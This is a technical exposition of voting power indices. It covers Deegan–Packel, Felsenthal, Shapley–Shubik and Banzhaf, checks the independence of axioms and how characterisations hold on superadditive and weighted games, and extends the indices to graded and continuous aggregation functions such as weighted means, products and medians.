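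The argument for counting only minimal winning coalitions is that winners who divide a prize have no reason to include a member whose support they don't need. This doesn't apply to influence, because one agent's vote can be decisive in a coalition where another's is superfluous. In [3; 2, 1, 1], when all three agents say yes, the proposal would fail without agent 1's vote, but either one of the other two could switch to no without changing the result.

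Even for shares, the index can give strange results. In [5; 3, 2, 1, 1, 1], the minimal winning coalitions are {1, 2}, the three coalitions of agent 1 with two of the small agents, and {2, 3, 4, 5}.

| Agent | Weight | Deegan–Packel | Shapley–Shubik |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 18/60 | 27/60 |
| 2 | 2 | 9/60 | 12/60 |
| 3, 4 and 5 (each) | 1 | 11/60 | 7/60 |

Agent 2 has twice the weight of agent 3 but a lower Deegan–Packel value. Agent 2 could replace agent 3 in any winning coalition, and the coalition would still win. But replacing agent 3 in {1, 3, 4} gives {1, 2, 4}, which no longer needs agent 4, so the index doesn't count that coalition. Agent 2 has the lower value because its extra weight makes other agents unnecessary.

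The index isn't self-dual either. In [5; 3, 2, 1, 1], it assigns 5/12 to agent 1 and 1/4 to agent 2. In the dual game, [3; 3, 2, 1, 1], it assigns 1/3 to each, even though agent 1 can win alone and agent 2 needs a partner.

Dan Felsenthal extended the incentive argument in 2016 with an index that counts only the winning coalitions with the fewest members. *Enriching the Felsenthal index with a priori unions for decision-making processes* (Mascareñas-Pazos, Lorenzo-Freire and Alonso-Meijide, 2025) explains the reasoning with a four-agent game in which one agent can win either with a single partner or with two others. If the winners share the prize equally, that agent would never choose the larger coalition, because it would get a third instead of half. Felsenthal also argued that smaller groups generally find it easier to agree.

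In [5; 3, 2, 1, 1, 1], the only smallest winning coalition is {1, 2}, so Felsenthal's index gives (1/2, 1/2, 0, 0, 0). Agent 2 is no longer below agent 3, but agents 3, 4 and 5 now get nothing even though they can affect the outcome. Agents 1 and 2 also get the same value, although agent 1 can win with any two of the small agents and agent 2 needs all three.

Axioms about single coalitions can also support equal sharing. In *Power in plurality voting games*, van den Brink, Dimitrov and Rusinowska (2025) study parliaments in which whether a coalition wins depends on how the other parties group themselves. One of their axioms, close to Malawski's, requires that when a coalition becomes a winner in some grouping, the values of all its members change equally. Other axioms fix how the gains compare between coalitions and require that members of losing coalitions in that grouping keep the same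 values. The only index that satisfies all the axioms gives every grouping the same weight, divides that weight equally among the winning coalitions, and divides each coalition's share equally among its members. This index doesn't count swings, so requiring equal changes within a coalition is compatible with very different views of importance.

The weakest point of these indices is the assumption that coalition members share the prize equally. In [5; 3, 2, 1, 1, 1], agent 1 gets half the prize in a coalition with agent 2. If that coalition forms, agents 3 and 4 get nothing, so they should be willing to join agent 1 for a fifth of the prize each, which would leave agent 1 with three fifths. Agent 1 therefore has a good reason to prefer the larger coalition, unless something other than bargaining forces the members to share equally.

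## Checking that no axiom is redundant and that the class of rules is large enough

A characterisation can be correct and still mislead its readers. If one axiom follows from the others, dropping it does not change the conclusion. A theorem about all simple games may also be false for the smaller class of rules that someone wants to study. Both problems are easy to miss, and published papers contain examples of each.

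### One index for each axiom

An axiom is *redundant* if every index that satisfies the rest of the list also satisfies that axiom. We call a list *independent* if it has no redundant axiom. To prove independence, we need one index per axiom that violates this axiom and no other. For Dubey's list, the following four work:

| Index | Axiom it violates | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute Banzhaf | Efficiency | The values sum to 3/4 in three-agent unanimity |
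| 1 for the pivot of the order 1, 2, ..., $n$, 0 for the rest | Symmetry | Agent $n$ gets 1 in the unanimity game on everyone |
| $1/n$ for everyone | Null property | In a dictatorship, the null agents get $1/n$ |
| Normalised Banzhaf | Transfer | For unanimity on {1, 2} and on {1, 3}, agent 1's total is 1, but for their maximum and minimum it is 14/15 |

We have already checked the two Banzhaf indices against the other axioms. The index in the second row has the formula

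$$p_i(v) = v(\{1, \dots, i\}) - v(\{1, \dots, i-1\}).$$

This index is efficient because the order has exactly one pivot, and it gives a null agent zero because a null agent is never the pivot. It satisfies transfer because its formula is linear in $v$. The index in the third row is efficient and symmetric, and it satisfies transfer because both sides of the transfer equation equal $2/n$.

Adding null agents doesn't change the normalised Banzhaf values of the others, so the last example works for every $n \ge 3$. Transfer is redundant for $n = 2$, because efficiency and the null property determine the values in the two dictatorships, and efficiency and symmetry give each agent 1/2 in the other two games. The absolute Banzhaf index is efficient for two agents, so it can't show that efficiency is not redundant, but half the Shapley–Shubik index can.

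Examples get harder to find as the list of axioms grows, because each must satisfy every axiom except the one it violates. Abe's list includes self-duality, which the pivot of a single order violates because the pivot of an order in one game is the pivot of the reverse order in the dual. Abe therefore averages over an order and its reverse.

There is also a general method, which *Axiomatizations for the Shapley-Shubik power index for games with several levels* uses in a wider setting. We choose the values in unanimity games and extend them linearly, which guarantees transfer. Suppose we give agent 1 twice the share of the others in three-agent unanimity, so that the values are (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), and keep the usual values in all other unanimity games. Majority is the sum of the three pairs' games minus twice this one, so its values are

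$$(1, 1, 1) - 2\,(1/2, 1/4, 1/4) = (0, 1/2, 1/2).$$

The index satisfies everything on Dubey's list except symmetry, and the agent it favours under unanimity gets nothing under majority.

The same method can test a side condition, such as the nonzero coefficient in Haimanko's characterisation by inactive agents. Suppose there are four agents, and a new index equals the Shapley–Shubik index in every unanimity game on fewer than four agents but gives everyone 0 in the unanimity game on all four. In the game with minimal winning coalitions {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {3, 4}, the coefficient of the four-agent unanimity game is 0, so the new index agrees with the Shapley–Shubik index and passes the averaging test. Without the side condition, the new index would satisfy all of Haimanko's axioms.

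Independent axioms can still be stronger than necessary. Dubey's proof applies efficiency only to unanimity games, so we could require the values to sum to 1 in those games alone, and the other three axioms would imply the same total in every other game.

### The redundant axiom in Lehrer's list

Lehrer didn't check whether the four axioms for the absolute Banzhaf index on simple games were independent. Casajus showed 22 years later that they are not, because symmetry follows from the dummy axiom, transfer and the condition that merging never hurts.

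Lehrer's proof uses symmetry only in unanimity games, so we examine those games. As we saw, transfer and merging make the values in two-agent unanimity sum to 1. Let these values be $a$ for agent 2 and $1-a$ for agent 3. Adding agent 1 as a null agent might change them, so we write $a'$ and $1-a'$ for their values in that game. Let $x_1, x_2, x_3$ be the values in three-agent unanimity.

- Merging agent 1 into agent 2 in three-agent unanimity leaves two-agent unanimity, so $x_1 + x_2 \le a$.
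- Now repeat Lehrer's comparison, which applies transfer to the dictatorship of agent 1 and the unanimity game on {2, 3}. Agents 1 and 2 have a total of $1 + a'$ across the two games and, as before, at most 1 in the maximum, [2; 2, 1, 1]. The minimum is three-agent unanimity, so $x_1 + x_2 \ge a'$.

Exchanging agents 2 and 3 gives $1 - a' \le x_1 + x_3 \le 1 - a$. When we add the two chains of inequalities, both bounds become 1, so

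$$2x_1 + x_2 + x_3 = 1.$$

Putting agent 2 or agent 3 in place of agent 1 gives the other two equations from the 2-efficiency proof, so each agent again gets 1/4. Then $a$ and $1-a$ are both at least 1/2, so both equal 1/2. For larger unanimity games, the same kind of comparison fixes the combined value of every pair of members, so all members have equal values.

The reason is easier to see with 2-efficiency, under which merging two agents leaves their total value unchanged. Add a null agent $k$ to a game $v$. If $k$ merges into agent $i$, the result is $v$ again. If $i$ merges into $k$, the result is $v$ with $k$ in place of $i$. The merged agent gets the same sum in both cases, so the agent's name can't affect its value. Casajus turns this argument into a full proof that 2-efficiency alone implies anonymity.

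The three remaining axioms in Lehrer's list are independent. The index that gives everyone 0 violates only the dummy axiom, the Shapley–Shubik index violates only the merging condition, and the square of the absolute Banzhaf index violates only transfer. The squared index satisfies the merging condition because $(b+c)^2 \ge b^2 + c^2$ for nonnegative $b$ and $c$.

Someone who accepts those three axioms therefore can't avoid the Banzhaf index by objecting to symmetry. An author's claim that axioms are independent also needs checking. In the same paper, Casajus withdraws his earlier claim that one of his own lists contained no redundant axiom.

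### When the maximum leaves the class

With four agents, the unanimity games on {1, 2} and {3, 4} are both weighted, with representations [2; 1, 1, 0, 0] and [2; 0, 0, 1, 1]. They are also both superadditive, because every winning coalition contains agents 1 and 2 in the first game and agents 3 and 4 in the second.

The maximum of the two games isn't superadditive, because the disjoint coalitions {1, 2} and {3, 4} both win. It isn't weighted either, for the same reason as the rule for three couples. If it had a quota $q$, the four weights would have to sum to at least $2q$ because {1, 2} and {3, 4} win, but to less than $2q$ because {1, 3} and {2, 4} lose.

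*Mergeable weighted majority games and characterizations of some power indices* (Armijos-Toro, Alonso-Meijide and Mosquera, 2024) gives a five-agent example with the games [13; 8, 6, 5, 1, 0] and [15; 1, 2, 5, 10, 10]. In their maximum, {1, 2} and {3, 4} win while {1, 4} and {2, 3} lose, so the same argument applies.

With three agents, all 18 simple games are weighted, so Dubey's theorem applies to weighted games without a new proof. With four agents, 148 of the 166 simple games are weighted. Taking the maximum of two rules can break superadditivity even with two agents, because the maximum of the two dictatorships is the rule under which either agent alone suffices.

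On these smaller classes, transfer applies only to pairs of games whose maximum and minimum also belong to the class, so it excludes fewer indices, and uniqueness needs a new proof.

### Games without disjoint winning coalitions

For superadditive simple games, the results are mixed.

| Characterisation | Still unique? |
|---|---|
| *On the uniqueness of the Shapley value* (Dubey's four axioms) | Yes |
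| Malawski | Yes |
| *Shapley-Shubik and Banzhaf Indices Revisited* | Yes, stated for this class |
| Casajus (dummy, 2-efficiency) | Yes |
| Lehrer (dummy, transfer, merging never hurts) | No |
| Einy and Haimanko (gain–loss) | No |
| Abe (self-duality, veto-free transfer) | No |

Dubey's induction works unchanged for superadditive games. It breaks a game $v$ into games whose winning coalitions all win in $v$. Removing winning coalitions can't create a disjoint pair of them, so every game in the proof is superadditive if $v$ is.

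Lehrer's theorem and the gain–loss theorem both fail on this class because transfer never relates an index's values in a dictatorship to its values in other games. Suppose agent 1 is the dictator in $u$, and $u \vee v$ is superadditive. Every winning coalition of $v$ must contain agent 1, so it also wins in $u$. Hence $u \vee v$ is $u$ and $u \wedge v$ is $v$, and transfer holds for any index. A dictatorship can't be the maximum or minimum of two other superadditive games either, because the dictator would have to win alone in at least one of them. We can therefore change an index in dictatorships alone without violating transfer.

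For example, one index gives a dictator 1 and equals half the Shapley–Shubik index in all other games. It satisfies symmetry, the dummy axiom and transfer. It also satisfies gain–loss, because the values sum to 1/2 in every game without a dictator, and any move from a dictatorship to another game lowers the dictator's value and raises someone else's. So the gain–loss characterisation no longer singles out the Shapley–Shubik index. The dummy axiom sets the scale only in dictatorships, and here that scale doesn't carry over to other games.

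On the class of superadditive simple games, Lehrer's axioms do not uniquely determine the absolute Banzhaf index. The index $p_i(v) = v(\{i\})$, which gives a dictator 1 and everyone else 0, also satisfies them. Merging two agents never lowers their total, because $v(\{i, j\})$ is at least $v(\{i\}) + v(\{j\})$ in a superadditive game, and the index also satisfies symmetry, the dummy axiom and transfer. In three-agent majority, it gives each agent 0, while the absolute Banzhaf index gives each agent 1/2.

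Casajus mistakenly remarks that Lehrer's theorem holds on superadditive simple games because its proof uses only such games. The proof uses the two-agent rule under which either agent suffices, and that rule isn't superadditive. Casajus uses the index $v(\{i\})$ to show that Lehrer's other theorem, for all TU games, fails on superadditive TU games. His own theorem still holds because 2-efficiency relates unanimity games to dictatorships directly, through merging.

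Abe's list instead fails because self-duality rules out no index here, since the dual of a superadditive game is either the same game or outside the class. Abe's example of an index that violates only self-duality gives every agent $1/n$ in the game where agent 1 needs any one partner. On this class, that index satisfies all five axioms.

### Weighted games alone

Dubey's induction can turn a weighted game into one that is not weighted. The game [4; 2, 2, 3, 1] has the minimal winning coalitions {1, 2}, {1, 3}, {2, 3} and {3, 4}. Removing {2, 3} from this list gives a game in which {1, 2} and {3, 4} win but {1, 4} and {2, 3} lose. No weights can represent this game, because the two winning coalitions would have the same total weight as the two losing ones.

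Uniqueness still holds on weighted games, but the proof is different. Any weighted game can be described by positive weights under which no two coalitions weigh the same, because small changes to the weights don't affect which coalitions win. When the quota equals the total weight, the rule is unanimity among everyone. As the quota is lowered, coalitions start to win one at a time, heaviest first, and the game at each step is weighted.

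Suppose that lowering the quota makes $S$ win and turns $v'$ into $v$. Every larger coalition that contains $S$ is heavier, so it already wins in $v'$. Hence $v = v' \vee u_S$, and $v' \wedge u_S$ is the rule that requires all of $S$ and at least one other agent. Call this rule $u_S^+$. Transfer gives

$$p_i(v) = p_i(v') + p_i(u_S) - p_i(u_S^+).$$

The rule $u_S^+$ is also weighted, with weight $n$ for each member of $S$, weight 1 for everyone else and quota $n|S| + 1$. Its values follow from Dubey's induction, which here produces only rules of the form "all of one set and at least one agent from another". Those rules are weighted by the same construction, with weight 0 for agents in neither set. So each step down determines the next game's values, and only the Shapley–Shubik index satisfies the four axioms. The argument also covers superadditive weighted games, because every winning coalition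 in the games it uses also wins in the final game, except in steps that involve only supersets of one of those coalitions.

Dubey's axioms also remain independent on both classes when there are at least three agents, because all the games in the first table above are weighted and superadditive.

Armijos-Toro and colleagues characterise two other indices on weighted games. One is the Colomer–Martínez index from 1995, which treats all minimal winning coalitions as equally likely and divides the prize within each in proportion to the members' weights. Their merging axiom combines the games' weights instead of taking the maximum, so that the merged game is still weighted. For instance, [4; 3, 2, 0] and [4; 3, 0, 1] merge into [4; 3, 2, 1].

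Their theorem, however, applies to descriptions of rules, not to the rules themselves. The games [4; 3, 2, 1] and [3; 2, 1, 1] have the same winning coalitions, but the Colomer–Martínez index gives (27/40, 8/40, 5/40) for the first and (2/3, 1/6, 1/6) for the second. The index is therefore unsuitable for measuring importance in the function itself, whatever axioms it satisfies.

### Reading a published characterisation

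- Take the class of games and the number of agents from the theorem, not from the introduction. Casajus's introduction lists simple games among the classes where his theorem holds and superadditive games as the exception, but his results show the reverse.
- Look for one index per axiom that violates only that axiom, and recompute its values in a small game. If the paper gives no examples, treat independence as unproved.
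- Make sure that every game in the uniqueness proof belongs to the class, especially maxima, minima and games with negative worths.
- If your own rules form a smaller class, try $v(\{i\})$ and the normalised Banzhaf index on the axioms there. Either may satisfy a list that excludes it on all simple games.
- If the index uses weights, compute it for two descriptions of the same rule.

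## Measuring importance when inputs and outputs are graded or continuous

The characterisations so far apply only to agents who say yes or no, but many aggregation functions take inputs with more than two possible values. In Bavaria, pupils can enter a Gymnasium, the most academic type of secondary school, without an entrance test if their grades in three subjects add up to at most 7. Kurz uses this as an example of a rule with six input levels (grades from 1, the best, to 6) and two output levels.

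### Graded rules and the four axioms

A *(j,k) simple game* has $j$ ordered levels of input, numbered 0 to $j-1$, and $k$ ordered levels of output, numbered 0 to $k-1$. The output is 0 if every agent chooses 0 and $k-1$ if every agent chooses $j-1$, and raising an input never lowers the output. The Bavarian rule is a (6,2) simple game if we number the grades from worst to best. The voting rule of a committee whose members may abstain is a (3,2) simple game, provided that an abstention ranks between no and yes. The (2,2) simple games are the ordinary simple games.

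Dividing each level by the highest one puts all inputs and outputs between 0 and 1. Letting the number of levels grow then leads to functions of continuous inputs. A *simple aggregation function* is a function $f$ from $n$ numbers in [0,1] to one number in [0,1] that sends all zeros to 0 and all ones to 1 and never falls when an input rises. We can rescale any other bounded interval, such as tax rates between 20% and 50%, to [0,1]. Kurz also requires $f$ to be continuous.

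The four axioms need little change:

- **Efficiency:** the agents' values sum to 1.
- **Symmetry:** two agents get equal values if swapping their inputs never changes the output.
- **Null property:** an agent whose input never changes the output gets 0.
- **Transfer:** $p_i(f) + p_i(g) = p_i(f \vee g) + p_i(f \wedge g)$, where $f \vee g$ and $f \wedge g$ take the larger and the smaller of the two outputs for each list of inputs.

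As with simple games, the maximum and minimum of two simple aggregation functions are also simple aggregation functions, but the sum is not. Outside yes–no voting, these axioms no longer determine a unique index, so we need another way to find candidate indices. Kurz starts from a model of how agents reveal their inputs.

### The roll-call model

Call the agents in random order and let each announce its input when called. At any moment there is a highest and a lowest output that the remaining agents could still bring about. Because $f$ is monotone, we find them by setting all the missing inputs to the top level or to 0. If $A$ is the set of agents who have already announced, the range of possible outputs is

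$$R_A(x) = f(x_A, \text{top}) - f(x_A, 0),$$

where $x_A$ stands for the inputs of the agents in $A$. An agent called after those in $A$ gets credit for the amount by which its announcement shrinks this range, $R_A(x) - R_{A \cup \{i\}}(x)$.

In yes–no voting, the range is 1 until some agent's vote settles the result and 0 from then on, so that agent gets all the credit. As mentioned in the first section, an agent's chance of settling the result is its Shapley–Shubik index, whatever the probability $p$ of a yes. In [3; 2, 1, 1], agent 1's chance depends on when it is called:

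| Agent 1 is called | Agent 1 settles the result if | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| First | it says no | $1-p$ |
| Second | the agent before it said yes, or both say no | $p + (1-p)^2$ |
| Third | at least one of the others said yes | $1-(1-p)^2$ |

The probabilities in each row vary with $p$, but they always sum to 2. Each position has probability 1/3, so agent 1 gets 2/3.

Dubey's theorem shows that the same thing happens in every simple game. For any fixed $p$, each agent's chance of settling the result is an index with four properties. It is efficient, because exactly one agent settles the result. It gives null agents 0 and interchangeable agents equal values. It satisfies transfer, because it is linear in the function. Only the Shapley–Shubik index has all four properties, so the chance equals that index for every $p$.

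Felsenthal and Machover proved the result from the axioms in 1996 because a direct count seemed too hard. Kurz later found a direct count, which also shows that the votes need not be independent. The result holds whenever the probability of a list of votes depends only on how many of them are yes. Kurz and colleagues report a later proof that it holds for no other distributions.

With three levels of input, the probabilities do matter. Suppose a proposal passes if agent 2 votes yes and agent 1 does not vote no, and each agent abstains with probability $m$. When called first, agent 1 settles the result only by voting no. When called second, it settles the result if agent 2 has voted yes. The probabilities of these two events sum to $1-m$, so agent 1 gets $(1-m)/2$. This is 1/2 if nobody ever abstains, 1/3 if all three options are equally likely, and close to 0 if agents nearly always abstain.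 (Kurz's own example has two agents with identical roles, so it can't show the effect. Each of them gets 1/2 whatever the common probabilities are.)

Extending the Shapley–Shubik index to graded inputs therefore requires choosing a distribution, and the usual choice makes all levels equally likely. With this choice, the index for $(j,k)$ simple games is the average credit over all orders and all lists of inputs, divided by $k-1$. For each output level $h$ from 1 to $k-1$, the *h-pivot* is the agent whose announcement settles whether the output will reach $h$. Equivalently, then, an agent's index is the average share of these $k-1$ levels for which it is the pivot.

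*Axiomatizations for the Shapley-Shubik power index for games with several levels* gives an example with two agents and three levels of input and output:

| | $x_2 = 0$ | $x_2 = 1$ | $x_2 = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 = 0$ | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| $x_1 = 1$ | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| $x_1 = 2$ | 2 | 2 | 2 |

If agent 1 is called first, an input of 0 or 1 leaves the whole range from 0 to 2 open, while an input of 2 fixes the output. Its credit is therefore 0, 0 or 2, which averages 2/3. If agent 2 is called first, its credit is 0, 1 or 2, which averages 1. The agent called second gets the rest of the 2 units, so agent 1 averages 1 when called second. Its mean over the two orders is 5/6, and dividing by $k-1 = 2$ gives 5/12. Agent 2 gets 7/12.

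The range is the distance from the lowest possible output to the highest, including any gaps between possible outputs. Here an input of 0 from agent 2 leaves only the outputs 0 and 2 possible, but the range is still 2. Kurz's original definition counted the possible outputs instead, which would give (1/3, 2/3). Kurz proved transfer for that version only on rules without such gaps. Continuous functions never have gaps, so the two versions agree for them.

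### Two measures for continuous functions

Replacing the sum over lists of inputs with an integral gives the first of the two measures in Kurz's 2018 paper, the *roll-call measure*:

$$\Phi_i(f) = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\text{orders}} \int_{[0,1]^n} \big( R_A(x) - R_{A \cup \{i\}}(x) \big)\, dx,$$

where $A$ is the set of agents called before $i$. The integral treats the inputs as independent and uniform on [0,1], though one could use another distribution.

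The measure is efficient because the credits in any order telescope. Suppose the order is 1, 2, ..., $n$, and write $R_h$ for the range after the first $h$ announcements. The credits sum to

$$(R_0 - R_1) + (R_1 - R_2) + \dots + (R_{n-1} - R_n) = R_0 - R_n.$$

Before anyone has spoken, the range is $f(1, \dots, 1) - f(0, \dots, 0) = 1$. After everyone has spoken, the highest and lowest possible outputs are both $f(x)$, so the range is 0. The agents' credits therefore add up to 1 for every order and every list of inputs, and so do their averages. Symmetry and the null property follow from the definition, and transfer holds because the formula is linear in $f$.

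Kurz's second measure is the average effect of moving one input from 0 to 1 while the others stay where they are:

$$\psi_i(f) = \int_{[0,1]^{n-1}} \big( f(x_{-i}, 1) - f(x_{-i}, 0) \big)\, dx_{-i},$$

where $x_{-i}$ stands for the inputs of everyone except $i$. If all inputs are 0 or 1 with equal probability, this average is the absolute Banzhaf index. It is also the credit that agent $i$ earns in the roll-call model when called last, since the others have then fixed their inputs and the remaining range is all due to $i$.

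The values $\psi_i(f)$ need not sum to 1, so Kurz divides each by their total. The total must be positive, which continuity guarantees. If we raise the inputs from 0 to 1 one at a time, some step must raise the output, and by continuity the same step also raises it for all nearby inputs of the other agents. Without continuity the total can be 0, as it is for the function of two or more inputs that outputs 1 if every input is exactly 1 and 0 otherwise. Moving one input from 0 to 1 changes this function's output only if all the others are exactly 1, which has probability 0.

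Before normalisation, $\psi$ satisfies transfer because it is linear in $f$. Kurz proves nothing about transfer for the normalised version, and two agents are enough to show that it fails. Take $f = x_1$ and $g = x_2^2$:

| Function | $\Phi$ | $\psi$ | $\psi$ normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| $x_2^2$ | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| **Sum** | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
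| $\max\{x_1, x_2^2\}$ | (7/12, 5/12) | (2/3, 1/2) | (4/7, 3/7) |
| $\min\{x_1, x_2^2\}$ | (5/12, 7/12) | (1/3, 1/2) | (2/5, 3/5) |
| **Sum** | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (34/35, 36/35) |

The failure comes from dividing by a total that varies, as with the normalised Banzhaf index. Here the total is 7/6 for the maximum and 5/6 for the minimum.

### Weighted means

Suppose that $f(x) = w_1 x_1 + \dots + w_n x_n$, with nonnegative weights that sum to 1. The width of the range of possible outputs is the total weight of the agents who have not yet announced their inputs, so agent $i$'s announcement reduces it by $w_i$, whatever the order and whatever the input. Moving $x_i$ from 0 to 1 also raises the output by $w_i$, so both measures give agent $i$ an importance of $w_i$.

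This remains true if we replace each $x_i$ by any continuous increasing function of $x_i$ that runs from 0 to 1. For example, both measures give (1/6, 2/6, 3/6) for $(x_1^2 + 2x_2^2 + 3x_3^2)/6$.

In a weighted mean, both measures record how far an agent could move the output, not how much its input usually does. For example, both measures give each agent 1/2 in $(x_1 + x_2^{100})/2$, although $x_2^{100}$ is close to 0 unless $x_2$ is very close to 1. With uniform inputs, agent 2 accounts for only about 5.5% of the variance of the output. Finding out which sensor causes the fluctuations in a reading therefore requires a different measure.

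### A product of powers

The two measures disagree on Kurz's other main example, $x_1 x_2^2 x_3^3$. As long as someone has not yet spoken, the lowest possible output is 0, and the highest is the product of the factors already announced. The average of $x^\alpha$ over [0,1] is $1/(\alpha+1)$, so the average ranges are as follows:

| Agents who have spoken | Average range |
|---|---|
| none | 1 |
| 1 | 1/2 |
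| 2 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1/4 |
| 1 and 2 | 1/6 |
| 1 and 3 | 1/8 |
| 2 and 3 | 1/12 |
| all | 0 |

Agent 1 is called first or last with probability 1/3 each, and directly after agent 2 alone or agent 3 alone with probability 1/6 each. Its value is therefore

$$\tfrac{1}{3}\big(1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\big) + \tfrac{1}{6}\big(\tfrac{1}{3} - \tfrac{1}{6}\big) + \tfrac{1}{6}\big(\tfrac{1}{4} - \tfrac{1}{8}\big) + \tfrac{1}{3} \cdot \tfrac{1}{12} = \tfrac{35}{144}.$$

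The same calculation for the others gives $\Phi = (35, 50, 59)/144$, or about (0.243, 0.347, 0.410).

The average-effect measure uses only the ranges before the last announcement, so $\psi = (1/12, 1/8, 1/6)$. These values sum to 3/8, and normalising gives (2, 3, 4)/9, or about (0.222, 0.333, 0.444). In general, for a product of powers $x_i^{\alpha_i}$, the normalised value is

$$\frac{\alpha_i + 1}{n + \alpha_1 + \dots + \alpha_n}.$$

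Agent 3 has the highest value under both measures because cubing makes its factor small on average. Once agent 3's input is fixed, the other agents can usually vary the output over only a small part of its range.

The formula also shows why weights in different functions are not comparable. In *Behavioral analysis of aggregation functions*, Marichal, Grabisch and colleagues call a variable's weight a naive measure of its importance, partly because a weight of 0.5 has different effects in an arithmetic and a geometric mean. With weights 0.9 and 0.1, the agents' importance in the arithmetic mean is (0.9, 0.1) under both measures. In the geometric mean, $x_1^{0.9} x_2^{0.1}$, it is about (0.69, 0.31) under $\Phi$ and (0.63, 0.37) under the normalised $\psi$. The agent with weight 0.1 is much more important in the geometric mean because an input of 0 from either agent makes the output 0.

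But both measures take this too far. As agent 2's weight shrinks towards 0, the agent's value falls only to 1/4 under $\Phi$ and 1/3 under the normalised $\psi$, even though its input then barely affects the output unless that input is extremely close to 0.

### Weighted medians

To find the agents' importance in a weighted median, we can split the function into yes–no votes. Assume that no set of agents has exactly half of the total weight, so that the median is always the input of one agent, and let $v$ be the weighted game in which a coalition wins if it has more than half. For any threshold $t$ between 0 and 1, the median exceeds $t$ exactly when the agents whose inputs exceed $t$ win in $v$. Hence

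$$f(x) = \int_0^1 v(\{i : x_i > t\})\, dt,$$

because the integrand is 1 for every $t$ below the median and 0 for every $t$ above it. The weighted median works like a separate vote at each threshold on whether the output should be higher.

Both measures are linear in $f$, so we can calculate them at each threshold and then average. With uniform inputs, every agent votes yes at threshold $t$ with probability $1-t$. By the result on roll calls, an agent's chance of settling the vote is its Shapley–Shubik index $\varphi_i(v)$, whatever this probability is. The average over all thresholds is therefore also $\varphi_i(v)$, so

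$$\Phi_i(f) = \varphi_i(v).$$

For the second measure, moving $x_i$ from 0 to 1 changes agent $i$'s vote from no to yes at every threshold. This matters at threshold $t$ if the other agents with inputs above $t$ form a swing for $i$. A particular coalition of $s$ agents forms with probability $(1-t)^s t^{n-s-1}$, and the average over $t$ is

$$\int_0^1 (1-t)^s\, t^{n-s-1}\, dt = \frac{s!\,(n-s-1)!}{n!}.$$

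This is the weight of the coalition in the Shapley formula, so $\psi_i(f) = \varphi_i(v)$ as well, and the values already sum to 1.

Kurz conjectured the result for $\Phi$ after checking every weighted median of this kind with up to nine agents, and the threshold argument proves it for any number of agents. For $\psi$, Kurz derived a long formula that counts agents whose departure would make a coalition lose, and suggested studying whether it could serve as a power index for simple games. The threshold argument shows that this formula is the Shapley–Shubik index in another form.

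We can check this on the weights 3, 1, 1, 1, 1, for which Kurz called the agents' importance ambiguous. The median is the input at which the running weight reaches 4. If the large agent's input is 1, the median is the highest of the other four inputs. If it is 0, the median is the lowest of them. The highest of four uniform inputs averages 4/5 and the lowest averages 1/5, so $\psi_1 = 3/5$. This equals the large agent's Shapley–Shubik index in [4; 3, 1, 1, 1, 1], whereas its normalised Banzhaf index is 7/11. Treating the median as a function of continuous inputs therefore removes the ambiguity between these two measures.

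This measure is modelled on the Banzhaf index but gives the Shapley–Shubik index, because the calculation is the same as in Straffin's model of voters who share a random yes-probability. The inputs here are independent, but the votes are related because all agents face the same threshold, so when it is low, everyone is likely to vote yes.

The argument for $\Phi$, however, unlike the one for $\psi$, works if the inputs are independent draws from any common distribution, not just the uniform one. If three agents' inputs nearly always lie very close to 1/2, moving one of them from 0 to 1 hardly changes the ordinary median, because the median always lies between the other two inputs. Every $\psi_i$ is then close to 0, while every $\Phi_i$ is still 1/3.

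### Two continuous extensions of a voting rule

The threshold argument never used the fact that $v$ was a weighted game. For any simple game, the function

$$\hat{v}(x) = \int_0^1 v(\{i : x_i > t\})\, dt$$

is the *Choquet extension* of $v$. It agrees with $v$ when all inputs are 0 or 1. Elsewhere, its output is the highest level that some winning coalition's members all reach. The extension of a unanimity game on all the agents is the minimum of their inputs, and the extension of the game in which any one agent suffices is the maximum. For [3; 2, 1, 1] it is $\min\{x_1, \max\{x_2, x_3\}\}$.

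*Measuring the influence of the k-th largest variable on functions* (2010) describes the same kind of function geometrically and calls it the *Lovász extension*. Each ordering of the inputs corresponds to a region of the cube $[0,1]^n$, and within each region the function is the unique affine function that matches the values at the region's corners.

A *multilinear extension*, which Guillermo Owen introduced in 1972, treats the inputs as probabilities instead:

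$$\bar{v}(x) = \sum_{S \subseteq N} v(S) \prod_{i \in S} x_i \prod_{i \notin S} (1 - x_i).$$

This is the probability that a proposal passes if each agent $i$ independently says yes with probability $x_i$. For [3; 2, 1, 1] it is $x_1(x_2 + x_3 - x_2 x_3)$.

The average effect $\psi$ is the Shapley–Shubik index for the Choquet extension, by the threshold argument, and the absolute Banzhaf index for the multilinear extension. In the multilinear case, $\psi_i$ is the probability that agent $i$ decides the vote when each other agent's probability of voting yes is drawn independently and uniformly. Each of those agents then votes yes with probability 1/2, independently of the others. *Influence and interaction indexes for pseudo-Boolean functions* (2012) interprets the Banzhaf index this way, as an average over all possible yes-probabilities when they are not known in advance.

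For [3; 2, 1, 1], the calculations are short:

- With the Choquet extension, moving $x_1$ from 0 to 1 raises the output from 0 to $\max\{x_2, x_3\}$, which averages 2/3. Moving $x_2$ raises it from $\min\{x_1, x_3\}$ to $x_1$, an average of 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6.
- With the multilinear extension, moving $x_1$ raises the output from 0 to $x_2 + x_3 - x_2 x_3$, which averages 3/4. Moving $x_2$ raises it by $x_1(1 - x_3)$, which averages 1/4.

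The roll-call measure does not depend on this choice. In the multilinear extension, averaging over an agent's uniformly distributed input has the same effect as setting it to 1/2. The average ranges are therefore the same as in a yes–no roll call with $p = 1/2$, and $\Phi$ again gives the Shapley–Shubik index.

| | Choquet extension | Multilinear extension |
|---|---|---|
| Roll-call measure $\Phi$ | Shapley–Shubik | Shapley–Shubik |
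| Average effect $\psi$ | Shapley–Shubik | Absolute Banzhaf |

In practice, the choice of index therefore often depends on which function the agents' inputs enter. If the inputs are positions on a scale and a rule like the median combines them, even the measure modelled on the Banzhaf index leads to the Shapley–Shubik index. If the inputs are independent probabilities of voting yes, someone who cares about the average effect should use the Banzhaf index.

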